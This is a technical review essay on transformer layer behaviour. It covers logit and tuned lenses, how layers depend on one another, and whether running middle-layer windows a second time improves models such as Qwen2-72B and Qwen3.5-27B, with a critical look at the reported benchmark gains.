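The logit lens works poorly on some other models, as Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, its top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model, it consistently gave some tokens too much probability and others too little. At most layers, its average prediction over a large sample of text differed from the model's average final prediction by a KL divergence of 4 to 5 bits.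 By comparison, the average final predictions of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters differ by 0.0068 bits.

There are two reasons for these failures. The remaining updates aren't zero on average, so removing them shifts the prediction. The layers also represent information in slightly different ways, which Belrose and colleagues call representational drift. The tuned lens corrects for both with

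tuned lens(x_i) = logit lens(A_i x_i + b_i),

where the matrix A_i translates layer i's representation into the form the output matrix needs, and the vector b_i stands in for the average of the missing updates. Each layer has its own A_i and b_i. Training adjusts them to minimise the KL divergence from the final prediction while the model itself stays frozen. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct next token, the lens has little incentive to learn anything the model doesn't know.

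Predictions from the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than those from the logit lens, and perplexity fell smoothly with depth. This is good evidence of convergence. A probe can rely on patterns that the model ignores, so Belrose and colleagues also erased the directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens. In one layer of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the effects of these erasures on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89.

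The evidence that the middle layers share a representation space is mixed. A lens trained on one layer of Pythia 12B usually worked on nearby layers with only slightly higher loss, but it worked less well on layers whose residual streams had less similar statistics. Neighbouring layers therefore nearly share a representation, while distant layers share it less fully. Sun and colleagues found high cosine similarity across all the middle layers, which is compatible with this result because a few large components can keep the similarity high while smaller ones change. Repeating a whole window of layers feeds the last layer's output back into the first, so the mismatch between representations should be larger for wider windows.

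Belrose and colleagues repeated the gradient test on Pythia 6.9B. In every layer, the update pointed against the gradient at least 95 percent of the time. The cosine similarities never exceeded 0.05 in size, but random vectors with the same 8.4 million dimensions almost never reach even 0.001. Even at 0.05, only 0.25 percent of the update's squared length lies along the gradient (0.05² = 0.0025). The test can't show whether the rest prepares information for later layers or other tokens, or does nothing useful.

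They also deleted each of this model's 32 layers in turn, a year before Lad and colleagues' larger study. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other single layer barely raised the loss. They reasonably took this as evidence that adjacent layers use similar representations, but the ensemble account predicts the same result. Deletion also can't show whether one layer could perform another's function.

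### Replacing a prediction instead of improving it

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applies the tuned lens to four models. In Pythia 6.9B, the top prediction after the first layer was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the end. Roughly 80 percent of those early predictions changed before the final layer. The paper calls this "guess-then-refine", although "refine" suggests that later layers correct the details of a roughly right prediction, and here they replaced most of the predictions.

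The lens itself might cause some of the guessing. When the residual stream holds little information about the next token, a probe trained to match the final output does best by predicting common words. But when lenses were trained with a thousandfold reduction in updates on the most common token, that token still dominated the predictions from early layers, so this explanation seems less likely.

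Their activation-patching experiment doesn't depend on the lens. While Pythia was answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU with A, B, C or D, they replaced the vector at the answer position in one layer with one from a run in which the model was labelling a sentence as positive or negative. Pythia still answered with a letter when the replacement was in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was in a later one. Before this transition, later layers could still determine which answers the question allowed, whereas after it the stream already held a set of options and the remaining layers chose among them. The layers on either side of the transition therefore do different jobs, even though the prediction converges.

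Convergence can also reverse in the last layers. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) gave models short family stories that ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, Juan is Kenneth's", which the models had to complete with a family relation. From about two-thirds of the depth, the logit lens put most of its probability on relation words in all the models, but in almost all of them some of that probability moved to other tokens in the last layers. On the longest stories, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer up to 50 percent of the time at intermediate layers but only 10 percent at the end, often because the top token had become a row of underscores. Curth and colleagues suspect that the plain prompt contributed to this, since the model's later training used a different format.

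### How layers depend on one another

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether deep models build on the results of earlier layers or spread the same computation over more layers. They ran their main experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers, using ten GSM8K problems.

Csordás and colleagues first measured the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream. It was fairly constant in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle and rose again in the last few layers. The cosine similarity between update and stream changed sign at about the same depth. It was negative through much of the first half, which suggests that layers were removing information, and positive in the second half, which suggests that they were strengthening existing features. Cosine similarity could fail to reveal a new feature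 if the same layer also erased an old one, so they also intervened on the model.

They ran each prompt normally, then again without layer s, and measured how much the update of every later layer l changed:

‖F_l − F̃_l‖ / ‖F_l‖,

where F̃_l is the update in the altered run. A value of 0 means that layer l didn't depend on layer s, and 1 means that the change was as large as the update itself. They kept the largest value over all tokens and prompts, so that a layer the model rarely needs would still show up.

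Skipping a layer in the first half strongly changed the updates of later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed them much less but affected the final prediction about as much. The second-half layers therefore contribute to the output without depending much on each other.

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues skipped a layer only up to a random position in the text and measured the effect on later tokens, which could only travel through attention. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few near the top. Under the logit lens, the prediction started to approach the final output at about the same depth. The first half seems to produce information that other tokens use, and the second half mostly adjusts the prediction for the current token.

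This independence may make repeating the second half less useful. If a layer hardly responds to small changes in its input, including its own first update, a second pass will roughly double that update without correcting it. Csordás and colleagues didn't run any layer twice, so this is only an inference from their results. Layers in the first half respond strongly to earlier layers' updates, so a second pass there could compute something new, though not necessarily useful.

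They also compared Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 billion and 14 billion parameters. For every pair of layers, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's residual stream from the smaller one's. The maps were most accurate between layers at the same relative depth, which suggested to them that the deeper model takes smaller steps through the same computation. If so, neighbouring layers in a deep model may well do similar work. But the maps compare residual streams rather than the updates each layer adds to them. Both models turn words into predictions, so their streams could match best at equal relative depth even if each layer in a model performed a different computation.

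The change around mid-depth is hard to locate precisely. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for it in Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and in versions trained for long reasoning. The point where updates begin to strengthen the stream fell between 56 and 75 percent of the depth in all but one of 36 tests. The point where the logit lens had covered half the distance to the final prediction fell between 75 and 95 percent in all but one. The exception was at layer 1, in a model where the point fell at layers 20 and 24 on other tasks, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are unstable. By either measure, the relative depth varied little with model size.

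Transformers trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins show a similar pattern. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) repeated the skipping experiments on 26 models from seven families, including models that fill in masked positions instead of predicting the next one. In most families, late layers had little effect on later computation, and this pattern was stronger in larger models. Larger models also made most of their progress in predicting mutation effects before the last layers.

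There were two exceptions. The pattern didn't grow stronger with size in ProGen3, which uses only some of its weights for each token. In ESM3, which takes both a protein's sequence and its structure as input, the earliest layers were the weakest. Its mutation predictions hardly improved over the first 60 percent of its layers. Representations of sequence and structure were very similar in those layers, so Siji and colleagues suspect that early layers mainly bring the two inputs into a common form. Late refinement isn't specific to language, but a model's inputs can change which layers contribute most.

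### Whether harder problems use more layers

If a model refined its answer until it was good enough, harder problems should need more layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score,

d = Σ l·e_l / Σ e_l,

where e_l measures how much layer l affects later tokens. The score rises if the later layers become more important. It didn't rise with the difficulty level of competition mathematics problems, or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. There were 20 examples at each level.

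They also replaced the residual stream at single tokens with an uninformative average, to find the depth at which the model stops needing each token. In an arithmetic problem with several steps, Llama 3.1 8B needed all the numbers until about the middle of the model and none of them much after that. If the model worked through the steps in successive layers, it should have needed the numbers for later steps deeper into the model. Hu and colleagues likewise found that models didn't consistently use more of their depth as tasks went from common-sense questions to school problems to competition mathematics. Models trained for long reasoning didn't use more of their depth either.

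Experiments with single-token answers gave different results. Curth and colleagues varied the number of family relations that a model had to combine in each story from two to ten. In several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answers to easier stories began to appear several layers earlier than answers to harder ones. Most smaller models showed little difference. Models also used more layers to move information between tokens when the stories were longer. These effects were clearer after fine-tuning on the task.

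Gupta and colleagues found that words such as "the" typically became the top prediction around layer 5 in Pythia 6.9B, while nouns and verbs did so around layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was three tokens long, the first token appeared around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. Belrose and colleagues found that Pythia 12B tended to settle on a prediction in later layers for examples it had learned late in training, with correlations from 0.16 to 0.66 across 11 tasks.

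These results conflict less than they seem to. Csordás et al. and Hu et al. combined measurements from many tokens of an answer, most of which may be easy to predict even when the problem is hard. The depth at which an answer becomes readable also differs from the number of layers that affect it. A model could use nearly all its layers in the same way for every token and still reach easy predictions at earlier layers.

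For repetition, this means some predictions may need more layers than the model has, but there is little evidence that this is common. Whether it happens also seems to depend on training. When Csordás and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, the models used more depth for later steps. The effect was strongest in a design that reuses its layers during training.

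### Specialised components

Other research describes layers as containing parts with particular functions. Elhage and colleagues, for instance, described induction heads, which continue patterns that occurred earlier in the text. If "Katya Orlova" has appeared once and the model reaches "Katya" again, they raise the probability of "Orlova". This takes two attention heads in different layers. The earlier head records, at each token, which token came before it. The later head uses this record to find a token preceded by "Katya" and copies it, so the earlier head must run first.

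The MLPs that recall facts also have specific functions, as do the middle layers that Shrestha and colleagues found important for arithmetic. Another pruning study, *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025), concluded that shallow layers matter most for retrieval and predicting ordinary text, while middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and generating answers. It also found that the results depended strongly on the task, metric and model.

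Csordás and colleagues found traces of such mechanisms in Llama 3.1 70B. They subtracted one layer's update from the input of one later layer at a time, so the change couldn't spread through the layers in between. In a few pairs, the earlier layer had a strong direct effect on the later one across tokens, and the two layers weren't always close together.

Specialised components are compatible with convergence, since each can supply a different part of the answer. They also need something like a shared space, because later heads have to use the output of earlier ones. But they conflict with the idea that all the middle layers perform the same operation, at least on tasks that depend on these components. If the layers did all perform the same operation, replacing them with copies of the centre layer should have done no harm, but Sun and colleagues found that it did more damage than skipping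 them.

A weaker claim, that only neighbouring layers overlap, could still be true. But the overlap that Lad and colleagues found between neighbouring MLPs was in the first half of the model, before the logit-lens prediction had moved far towards the final output. Anyone who argues for repetition from both overlap and convergence would therefore struggle to find a window of layers that has both.

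Specialised layers could nevertheless be worth running twice. An induction head would probably find the same match again and add the same evidence, but a layer that recalls facts might benefit more from a second pass. To name the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, a model has to identify France before it can look up Paris. If it identifies France only after the layers that store capitals have run, a second pass would let those layers apply the same operation to an input that now includes France.

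### Why readable information doesn't imply a useful second pass

The middle layers' representations are often better than the final ones for purposes other than predicting the next token. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer's output as a representation of whole texts on 32 tasks, such as classifying and grouping documents. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement was between 2 and 16 percent depending on the model, and the best layer was often near the middle.

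Skean and colleagues also measured how widely a text's token vectors spread over different directions, using the entropy −Σ p_i ln p_i, where p_i is the share of the vectors' total squared length along the i-th principal direction. In models trained to predict the next token, this entropy dipped in the middle layers. The researchers suggest that these layers keep useful information and discard noise, while the last layers specialise for the training task.

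A probe measures what the stream contains after a layer has run, which doesn't establish that extra computation would help most in the middle layers. If a layer adds F(x) to the stream x, a second pass adds F(x + F(x)). The value of that pass depends on this second update and on whether the later layers can use the result. If a document's topic can already be decoded from the stream, another pass may leave that information alone, strengthen it or overwrite it. A second round of compression could remove more noise, or remove details needed to predict the next token.

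Poor probe accuracy is just as ambiguous. The information might be missing, in which case more computation could help, or present in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probing the stream before and after a second pass wouldn't resolve this ambiguity, because the probe was trained on data from single passes. A drop in accuracy could mean that the second pass destroyed the information or only changed its form.

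## What the stages picture does and does not predict about repetition

In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues hypothesize four stages that describe what layers do in one ordinary pass through a model. The paper doesn't predict how many times a layer can run. Other researchers connected the stages to repetition. Chen and colleagues expect layers that are safe to delete to be safe to repeat. They also list repetition among the changes that middle layers survived in Lad and colleagues' experiments. This overstates the evidence, because Lad and colleagues based their claim of robustness on deleting and swapping layers, and their small repetition test mostly measured entropy. Lys and colleagues reason that if depth sets the number of refinement steps, looping should add more of them. The predictions in the rest of this section are also inferences, and most need assumptions beyond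 the four stages.

### Deletion and repetition as opposite errors

With x again standing for the residual stream entering a layer or window and F(x) for the update, the later layers receive one of three inputs:

- x, if the program deletes the layer or window
- x + F(x), if it runs once
- x + F(x) + F(x + F(x)), if it runs twice

Training fitted the later layers to the input x + F(x), so it is natural to measure error from there. Deletion gives an error of −F(x), and a second pass gives an error of +F(x + F(x)). If the second update equals the first, repetition produces as large an error as deletion, in the opposite direction. If the second update is zero, the extra pass has no effect.

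Chen and colleagues' argument is strongest when the errors are small and the second update equals the first. Deleting a layer should then change the predictions about as much as running it twice, because the KL divergence from the original model grows with the square of the error, so reversing the error makes little difference.

Perplexity can distinguish between adding to a layer's update and removing it, since adding might lower the loss where removing raises it. But more of the same update is unlikely to help on average, because gradient descent could have enlarged the update by changing the output weights of the layer's attention and MLP if that had predicted the training text better. This argument is weaker for tasks unlike the training data.

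Swapping adjacent layers is slightly closer to repetition than deletion is. Both the swapped order 1-2-4-3-5 and a repeated two-layer window, such as 1-2-3-4-3-4-5, send layer 4's output back to layer 3. But a swap sends the stream back by only one layer, while Ng's seven-layer window sends it from layer 51 to layer 45. In a swap, layer 3 also runs on a stream that doesn't yet contain its own update, whereas in repetition its second pass runs on one that does. Tolerance of swaps is therefore some reason to expect repeating narrow windows to work, but very little reason to expect the same of wide ones.

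### When each update is r times the previous one

Suppose that every pass adds an update in the same direction, and that each update is r times as large as the one before. After K passes the total is

F(x) × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(K−1)).

The table gives this total as a multiple of the first update. The original model's total is 1, and deletion's is 0.

| r | K = 2 | K = 3 | K = 4 | With endless passes |
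|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.44 | 2.95 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | grows without limit |
| 1.2 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | grows without limit |

The error is the distance of the total from 1. After four passes, it is 0.875 at r = 0.5, which is smaller than the error from deletion. It is 3 at r = 1 and about 4.37 at r = 1.2. If KL divergence kept growing with the square of the error, it would be 9 and 19 times as large in those two cases as it is for deletion. The square rule probably doesn't hold for errors this large, but small differences in r still add up quickly over repeated passes.

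Repeating the layers many times can cause more error than deleting them, even if the updates shrink. If each update is r times the previous one, with r between 0 and 1, the error approaches r/(1 − r) times the error from deletion as the number of passes grows. It therefore ends up larger than the error from deletion if r is above 0.5. At r = 0.8, the loop settles at a point four times as far from the trained output as the output with the layers deleted.

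Every row of the table has the same first update, so a deletion experiment would give the same result for all of them. Deletion measures the effect of applying F once and can't reveal r, which is why it couldn't distinguish the toy layers with r = 0.5 and r = 1 described earlier.

The swap experiments offer only a hint about r. Lad and colleagues found that attention and MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL and a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model mostly stayed similar when a layer swapped places with its neighbour, although attention in the second half of Pythia was more sensitive to position. If a neighbour's update hardly changes what a layer adds, the layer's own earlier update may not change it much either. In that case r would be close to 1, and each pass would add roughly the same update. But a layer might respond more strongly to its own update than to a neighbour's, for example by adding a feature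 only when the feature is missing. Running a window twice in a frozen model and comparing the size and direction of the two updates would test this directly.

### What a single ratio leaves out

Real updates have thousands of dimensions, so the second can point in a different direction from the first. *Accordion* (2026) gives an example from a model trained to loop. The model is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. In layers 7 to 12, the experts' outputs on the second pass were comparable in size to those on the first pass but nearly perpendicular to them. Removing everything the second pass added raised the model's loss, so the new direction wasn't just noise. A size ratio of 1 fits both this case and an exact repeat of the first update. Four updates of equal size, all perpendicular to each other, would add up to twice the length of the first update,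 while four exact repeats would add up to four times its length.

Many cases will lie in between. *SMELT* (2026) covers models trained to run the middle half of their layers twice. The second update was larger than the first in all 16 configurations, and the size ratios for the updates and their components ranged from 1.2 to 3.5. In the largest model, the cosine similarity between a layer's two updates averaged 0.56. With that similarity, a second update 1.2 times as long as the first would add 0.67 times the first update's length in the same direction and 0.99 times its length at right angles. These models had lower loss than comparable models without a loop, so a growing update isn't necessarily harmful when the later layers have trained with it.

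There is some evidence that the direction of the change made by looping matters in frozen models too. As a control, Lys and colleagues replaced that change with random noise of the same size. Across 17 combinations of model and benchmark, their most reliable form of damped looping scored higher than noise in 14, tied in two and scored lower in one. Most of the differences were smaller than the standard errors, but the pattern suggests that a second pass is more useful than random noise.

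Normalisation can make a residual stream look as though it has settled when it is still growing at every pass. A pre-norm layer rescales its input, so doubling the length of every token's vector leaves the layer's update almost unchanged. Growth in the stream therefore doesn't shrink later updates, but it does make each one change the stream's direction less, because adding a fixed vector turns a long vector by a smaller angle than a short one. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) found this in randomly initialised 12-layer pre-norm models. The length of the stream grew without limit, yet its cosine similarity to later states was high.

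When Chen and colleagues rescaled the stream to a fixed length at each pass through a frozen Qwen3 model, accuracy still fell sharply with three or more passes. They concluded that the stream's direction was also drifting.

In models trained to loop, updates can shrink from pass to pass. *BeNice! Closing Looping's Inference-Memory Gap via KV-Sharing* (2026) reports that in two such models, Huginn and Parcae, the change per pass becomes smaller relative to the state. That measure would also fall if the state grew by the same amount on every pass. But Blayney and colleagues measured the absolute distance between the state at each pass and the state after 128 passes, and it fell quickly in both models and in a Llama model retrained to loop. A fourth model, Ouro, kept drifting.

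The three models that settled all feed the original input back into the loop at every pass, and Ouro doesn't. Every untrained design that Blayney and colleagues tested without this feature was unstable. An ordinary frozen model also lacks it, so the stability of trained loops is a poor guide to r in a model trained without a loop.

The effect on the output also depends on the later layers. Suppose a neuron in a later layer activates only when a feature exceeds a threshold. Deleting the layer that supplies the feature switches the neuron off, while doubling the feature by repeating that layer leaves it on, so deletion would do more damage than repetition. If the neuron instead activates only when the feature is unusually strong, repetition would do more damage than deletion.

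Later layers may also repair the damage from deletion. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models that make predictions from tables of data, warns that this affects how researchers should interpret deletion experiments. A layer with a large and important update can look dispensable if later layers make up for its absence. Later layers may be less able to remove the extra update that comes from repeating a layer, in which case the deletion experiment would make repetition look safer than it is.

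### Predictions and how to test them

Given these limits, the four stages and the deletion results support five predictions about frozen models.

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Early and final layers don't tolerate repetition | Repeating them costs no more than repeating a middle window of the same width |
| One extra pass through a middle window does limited damage | At K = 2, most middle windows do much more damage than deleting the same layers |
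| Tolerance of deletion doesn't guarantee tolerance of many passes | Windows that are safe to delete reliably stay safe as K rises |
| A benefit requires the operation to be useful on its own output | Enlarging the first update, without a second pass, gives the same gain |
| Reasoning tasks are the most sensitive | Arithmetic holds up as well as common-sense questions or ordinary text |

The case against repeating early layers is fairly strong. The first layer works as an extension of the embedding, but on a second pass its input is no longer an embedding. Its update clearly matters, so a second pass could be harmless only if it added very little or if what it added had no effect on the later layers.

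The prediction is less certain for the final layers. Repeating them could distort the output by suppressing the same tokens twice, but swapping GPT-2's last two layers did little harm, and repeating layers at 80 to 90 percent of the depth improved Qwen 2.5's score on HellaSwag. If that result held for other models and tasks, either the boundary would have to move to the last layer or two, or the prediction would be wrong.

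The second prediction assumes that r isn't much larger than 1 and that the later layers can handle repeated layers about as well as missing ones. A fair test has to compare deleting a window with repeating the same window. Lad and colleagues deleted one layer at a time, so their results can't show that a window of seven layers is safe to remove, let alone to repeat.

The third prediction is a warning about what deletion results can't establish. A single window that survives deletion but fails at K = 4 would show that tolerating deletion doesn't guarantee tolerating repetition. If the damage from deletion reliably predicted the damage from four or eight passes across many windows and models, r would have to be small in the layers that are safe to delete. That would be a substantial discovery about how transformers work, and the stages hypothesis gives no reason to expect it.

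Whether a second pass helps depends on the operation being repeated. Converting 212 degrees Fahrenheit to Celsius gives 100, and applying the same formula again gives a meaningless 37.8. But if we estimate the square root of 2 by averaging a guess with 2 divided by the guess, each repetition improves the estimate. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then about 1.417, then about 1.414. We can't tell from the stages picture which kind of operation the middle layers perform. If prediction neurons simply add the same evidence again, the model becomes more confident without any new information. If a layer can use a result from the first pass, as in the Eiffel Tower example, the second pass might correct a mistake.

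Enlarging the first update is a control that can separate these two explanations. A researcher would multiply F(x) by a constant, chosen to match the size of the change from the second pass, and run the later layers as usual. If accuracy rose as much as it does with a second pass, the gain would come from amplification and the second computation would be unnecessary. Rescaling the model's confidence before comparing perplexities, as Sukthanker and Cameron did, removes another source of apparent improvement.

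The last prediction comes mainly from pruning research, in which arithmetic and code suffered more than other tasks. *Llama SLayer 8B* (2024) reports a more extreme result in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, where accuracy on GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval fell to zero after either layer deletion or layer insertion. The researchers therefore had to use multiple-choice tests to compare layers. The damage was much less uniform in the newer models that Shrestha and colleagues tested. Inserting a layer also isn't necessarily the same as running an existing one again.

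If a model needs particular middle layers for arithmetic, running them again could disrupt the calculation or let the model complete another step of it. The stages picture therefore predicts that reasoning scores should change the most, but not whether they will rise or fall. Single-digit arithmetic problems like those of Shrestha and colleagues would be an especially informative test.

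## Running a middle window a second time

An early sign that this might work was Goliath-120B, which a developer known as Alpin released in November 2023. It merges two fine-tuned versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model by alternating overlapping runs of their layers. After about 16 layers of one version, the residual stream goes back to around layer 8 of the other, and similar backward jumps follow through the rest of the model. Because both versions come from the same base model, this is close to running most of Llama 2's layers twice.

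Nobody trained Goliath after the merger, so its layers received input unlike any in their training, yet it still wrote fluent text. Ng was more impressed that the model worked at all than by how well it wrote, and decided to try the same kind of jump inside a single model.

### Ng's search on Qwen2-72B

Ng tested every possible window of the 80-layer Qwen2-72B, repeating one window at a time, for a total of 3,241 configurations including the unmodified model. A full benchmark for each would have taken far too long on two gaming cards, so Ng scored them with two short probes.

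One probe had 16 arithmetic problems, such as finding the cube root of a very large number, which the model had to answer without writing out any steps. Answers earned partial credit for correct digits. The other probe had 16 scenes from EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding in which the model reads a dialogue and rates the strength of four emotions from 0 to 10. The two tasks have little in common, so if repeating a window helps with both, it might help more generally.

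Ng chose layers 45 to 51, at 56 to 65 percent of the depth. Posting on the forum Hacker News as dnhkng (2026), in *How I topped the HuggingFace open LLM leaderboard on two gaming GPUs*, Ng reported that repeating a single layer did nothing, very wide windows made the model worse, and only windows of about seven layers worked. Ng concluded that training produces "circuits", groups of consecutive layers that carry out one operation together and have to run as a whole.

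Ng then repeated the same window of layers in a version of Qwen2-72B that the developer Maziyar Panahi had fine-tuned, and submitted the resulting model to the Open LLM Leaderboard. The table compares the scores on Ng's model card with those Panahi lists in *calme-2.1-qwen2-72b* for the same model without the repeated layers.

| Benchmark | Task | Unmodified | Layers 45–51 run twice | Change in points | Change Ng reports |
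|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 81.63 | 79.96 | −1.67 | −2.05% |
| BBH | Assorted reasoning puzzles | 57.33 | 58.77 | +1.44 | +2.51% |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition problems | 36.03 | 38.97 | +2.94 | +8.16% |
| GPQA | PhD-level science questions | 17.45 | 17.90 | +0.45 | +2.58% |
| MuSR | Long multi-step word problems | 20.15 | 23.72 | +3.57 | +17.72% |
| MMLU-Pro | Ten-option exam questions | 49.05 | 49.20 | +0.15 | +0.31% |
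| Average | | 43.61 | 44.75 | +1.14 | +2.61% |

Ng's percentages are relative to the original score, so the 17.72 percent gain on MuSR is a rise of 3.57 points from a low starting score. *Challenging Human-Level Models* describes MuSR as a test with murder mysteries and problems about assigning tasks to characters. The IFEval score fell, although the Hacker News post says that performance improved on all the leaderboard's benchmarks.

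MuSR and MATH account for 95 percent of the rise in the average. MuSR has only about 750 questions, and its standard error is roughly 3 points on the leaderboard's scale, which puts random guessing at 0, so its gain of 3.57 points could easily be luck. The gain of 2.94 points on MATH is better evidence because that test has about 1,300 problems. MMLU-Pro is by far the largest of the six tests, with around 12,000 questions, and its score hardly changed. The fall on IFEval is about one standard error, so it isn't strong evidence of harm.

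Panahi also trained calme-2.2 by the same process as the original model, but for longer and with some different settings. It scored 16.52 on MuSR and 41.16 on MATH, so a modest change in training moved both scores by at least as much as repeating the layers did. But its average was only 0.21 points below the original's, because its gains and losses nearly cancelled. Repeating the layers raised five of the six scores and moved the average by more than five times as much.

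Ng chose the window without using any of the six leaderboard benchmarks, a strength that many later results lack. A window that did well on 32 short questions only by luck would not be expected to do well on competition mathematics. However, Ng submitted several models, and people remember the one that came first on the leaderboard. *RYS-Llama3.1-Large*, *RYS-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* and *RYS-Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct* averaged 41.60, 26.44 and 28.38.

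### The second search, on Qwen3.5-27B

Ng didn't publish an account of the method until March 2026. By then there were much stronger open models, and later that month *LLM Neuroanatomy II* reported the same kind of search on Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64 layers. Ng plotted the results as heatmaps, with one cell for each window, red where the score rose and blue where it fell. The red cells were for windows in the middle of the model. The red region was smaller and had sharper edges for emotions than for arithmetic.

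Repeating layers 24 to 34 gave the largest gain in arithmetic, raising that score by 0.120 and the emotion score by 0.090, both on a scale from 0 to 1. Repeating layers 29 to 33 gave the largest gain in emotion, 0.098, and raised the arithmetic score by 0.064. This narrower window achieved about three-quarters of the wider window's combined gain with fewer than half the extra layers.

To explain why the middle was the right place to repeat layers, Ng ran four short texts through the model: a sentence about photosynthesis, a line of verse about the moon, and a Chinese translation of each. Averaged over the layers, a text and its translation had a cosine similarity of 0.920, compared with 0.882 for two different texts in the same language and 0.835 for two different texts in different languages. From about layer 15 onward, similarity depended more on a text's meaning than on its language. Evan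 Maunder, a reader of the first post, had done a similar experiment with one sentence in English, Mandarin and Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits.

The three groups were easier to tell apart once Ng had subtracted the average of the four vectors at each layer. In layers 0 to 5, texts in the same language were more alike. From about layer 10 to layer 50, translations were more alike and the other pairs had negative similarities. This pattern no longer held after about layer 55. Ng thinks the model first encodes the text, then reasons in a form that doesn't depend on language, and then turns the result back into words. On this view, a program can repeat layers in the middle phase because they all work with the same kind of representation.

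The negative similarities are weak evidence for Ng's view that the model actively separates content from language, because subtracting the average would produce them anyway. Four vectors with their average removed must add up to zero, so if they have equal lengths, their six pairwise cosines average −1/3. If the two pairs of translations each have a cosine of 0.5, the other four pairs must average −0.75, whatever the model is doing. The raw similarities don't have this problem, though they come from only two texts and their translations.

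More importantly, the curves compare different texts at the same layer. A loop from layer 34 back to layer 24 depends on whether the same text is represented similarly at those two depths, which is closer to what Sun and colleagues measured. The curves are also too coarse to choose a window, because they mark some 40 layers as suitable and several hundred windows fit inside that range.

### Re-measuring the winners

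Ng also searched for combinations of windows. One search started from the best single windows, added others step by step and tested 3,024 combinations. The best one repeated four windows, used 48 percent more compute and gained 0.240 on the two probes together, compared with 0.210 for layers 24 to 34 alone. For another search, Ng trained a small statistical model on 4,643 measured configurations to predict the scores of new ones. It ranked held-out configurations well (a rank correlation of 0.93 for the combined score), so Ng used it to score two million candidates and then measured the top 100.

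Ng then retested 397 configurations that had done well, using larger test sets of 120 arithmetic problems (half of them square roots) and 139 EQ-Bench scenes. Four of these formed the efficiency frontier: no other configuration scored higher with the same or less compute.

| Layers run twice | Extra layer runs | Arithmetic gain | Emotion gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 1.6% | +0.018 | +0.095 | +0.112 |
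| 31–33 | 4.7% | +0.021 | +0.097 | +0.118 |
| 30–34 | 7.8% | +0.028 | +0.098 | +0.126 |
| 26–33 | 12.5% | +0.028 | +0.101 | +0.129 |

All four configurations on the frontier are single contiguous windows. Their highest combined gain, 0.129, is also the highest of all 397 configurations, because a frontier always includes the top scorer regardless of how much extra computation it needs. The elaborate combinations had led the search at 0.240 but lost their advantage on the larger tests.

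Repeating layer 33 alone gave 94 percent of the widest window's emotion gain and 87 percent of its combined gain. This is hard to reconcile with Ng's earlier conclusion that repeating a single layer does nothing and that circuits have to run whole. Ng notes, half joking, that one layer also counts as a block, and takes the frontier as evidence for a core circuit around layers 30 to 34. But if that circuit worked only as a unit, repeating one of its layers should have achieved very little.

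All four windows contain layer 33 and raise the EQ-Bench score by almost the same amount, so the gains probably have a single cause. That cause could be a shift in the numerical ratings EQ-Bench requires, rather than better reasoning about emotions. If the unmodified model tends to rate emotions too high or too low, any change that moves its ratings in the right direction could raise the score. Multiplying layer 33's ordinary update by a constant, the control described in the previous section, would test whether the gain depends on computing the layer a second time.

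When Ng ran single layers two to eight times on the original 16 scenes, no layer gained more than 0.013 on emotion, yet layer 33 gained 0.095 on 139 scenes. The small probe may have missed the effect. Alternatively, the unmodified model's score on the larger set may have been too low, which would give every configuration the same spurious gain. Measuring the baseline again, or on another set of scenes, would show which explanation is right.

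### How precise the boundaries are

Other developers soon made a stronger version of the circuit claim. *Duplicate 3 layers in a 24B LLM, logical deduction .22→.76. No training*, the announcement of a search tool called LLM Circuit Finder, describes circuits of three or four layers with sharply defined boundaries. Its main example is Devstral, a 24-billion-parameter coding model from Mistral. Running layers 12 to 14 twice raised Devstral's accuracy from 22 to 76 percent on logical deduction puzzles, from 48 to 64 percent on GSM8K and from 72 to 78 percent on a programming test. Each test had 50 questions.

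The puzzle score rose by 27 questions out of 50, far too many to be luck, but the cause is less clear. The unmodified model's 22 percent is close to guessing if a puzzle has five options, which is surprisingly bad for a model of this size. Perhaps it often gave its answers in a form that the scoring program didn't accept, and the second pass changed the form. The other two gains are eight questions and three questions.

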